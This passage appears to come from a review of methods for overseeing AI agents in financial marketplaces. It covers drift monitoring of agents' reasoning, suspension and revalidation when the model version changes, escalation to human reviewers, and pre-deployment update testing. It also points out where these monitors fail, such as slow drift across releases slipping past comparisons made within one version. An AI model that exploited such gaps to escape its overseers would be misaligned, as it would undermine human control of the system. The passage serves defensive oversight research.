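Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose rules for financial institutions that run AI agents. The institution averages 50 to 500 samples of each agent's written reasoning into a baseline, and a monitor measures how far the latest 100 samples have moved from it. When the provider changes the model version, the institution suspends the agent, discards the baseline, clears the buffer of recent samples, and lets the agent return only after it passes validation and has a new baseline.

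Restarting the record at every model release prevents the false alarms that come from comparing two versions, but it makes slow drift across releases hard to detect. Suppose the provider updates the marketplace model every six weeks and the population's φ rises by 0.05 per version, from 0.50 under the first version to 0.65 under the fourth. Under a single version, φ differs between the two halves of the record by about 0.025, which is less than half a standard error. The first and fourth versions differ by 0.15, or about four standard errors, but the operator can see this only by archiving the old data and comparing segments across versions.

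After a provider-wide change, the rule would suspend most of the marketplace's agents at once, which is a much larger shock than any test described here. Suspending them in small groups would be safer.

Their two-stage response is better suited to populations. A moderate deviation sends the agent to a human reviewer, and only a large or persistent one takes it offline. They tested it only on 17 simulated agents with artificial data, and it flagged all seven altered agents and none of the other ten. They acknowledge that the thresholds may be too optimistic if real data are autocorrelated, as data from a population near a bifurcation would be.

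Chishti and colleagues propose testing an update before adopting it. The operator writes down requirements, groups the tests by type of risk, and blocks any version that falls short in any group. In their example, generated database code must pass more than 95% of its tests, and every structured output must be correctly formatted. Their trial with Claude models used 25 prompts, which they ran and partly checked by hand. Database and login functions stayed stable between versions, but structured outputs changed more, and a single average score would have hidden this difference. They chose the thresholds by intuition and leave open how many runs a reliable verdict needs.

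Testing an update before deployment can keep a harmful step from reaching the population, and it leaves the old record intact. It requires a version that the operator can pin, so it doesn't protect against silent changes or work once the provider retires the old model. Abbas and colleagues recommend measuring, at every update, the share of test requests on which the old and new versions choose differently. In a marketplace, that share would probably reveal a level step but could miss a recovery step, because two versions can agree on every isolated request and still differ in how closely they follow their peers. An operator could catch this difference by including other agents' recent choices in the test prompts and adding a replay that the new version must pass, for example by not raising the half-life of a test shock by more than a quarter.
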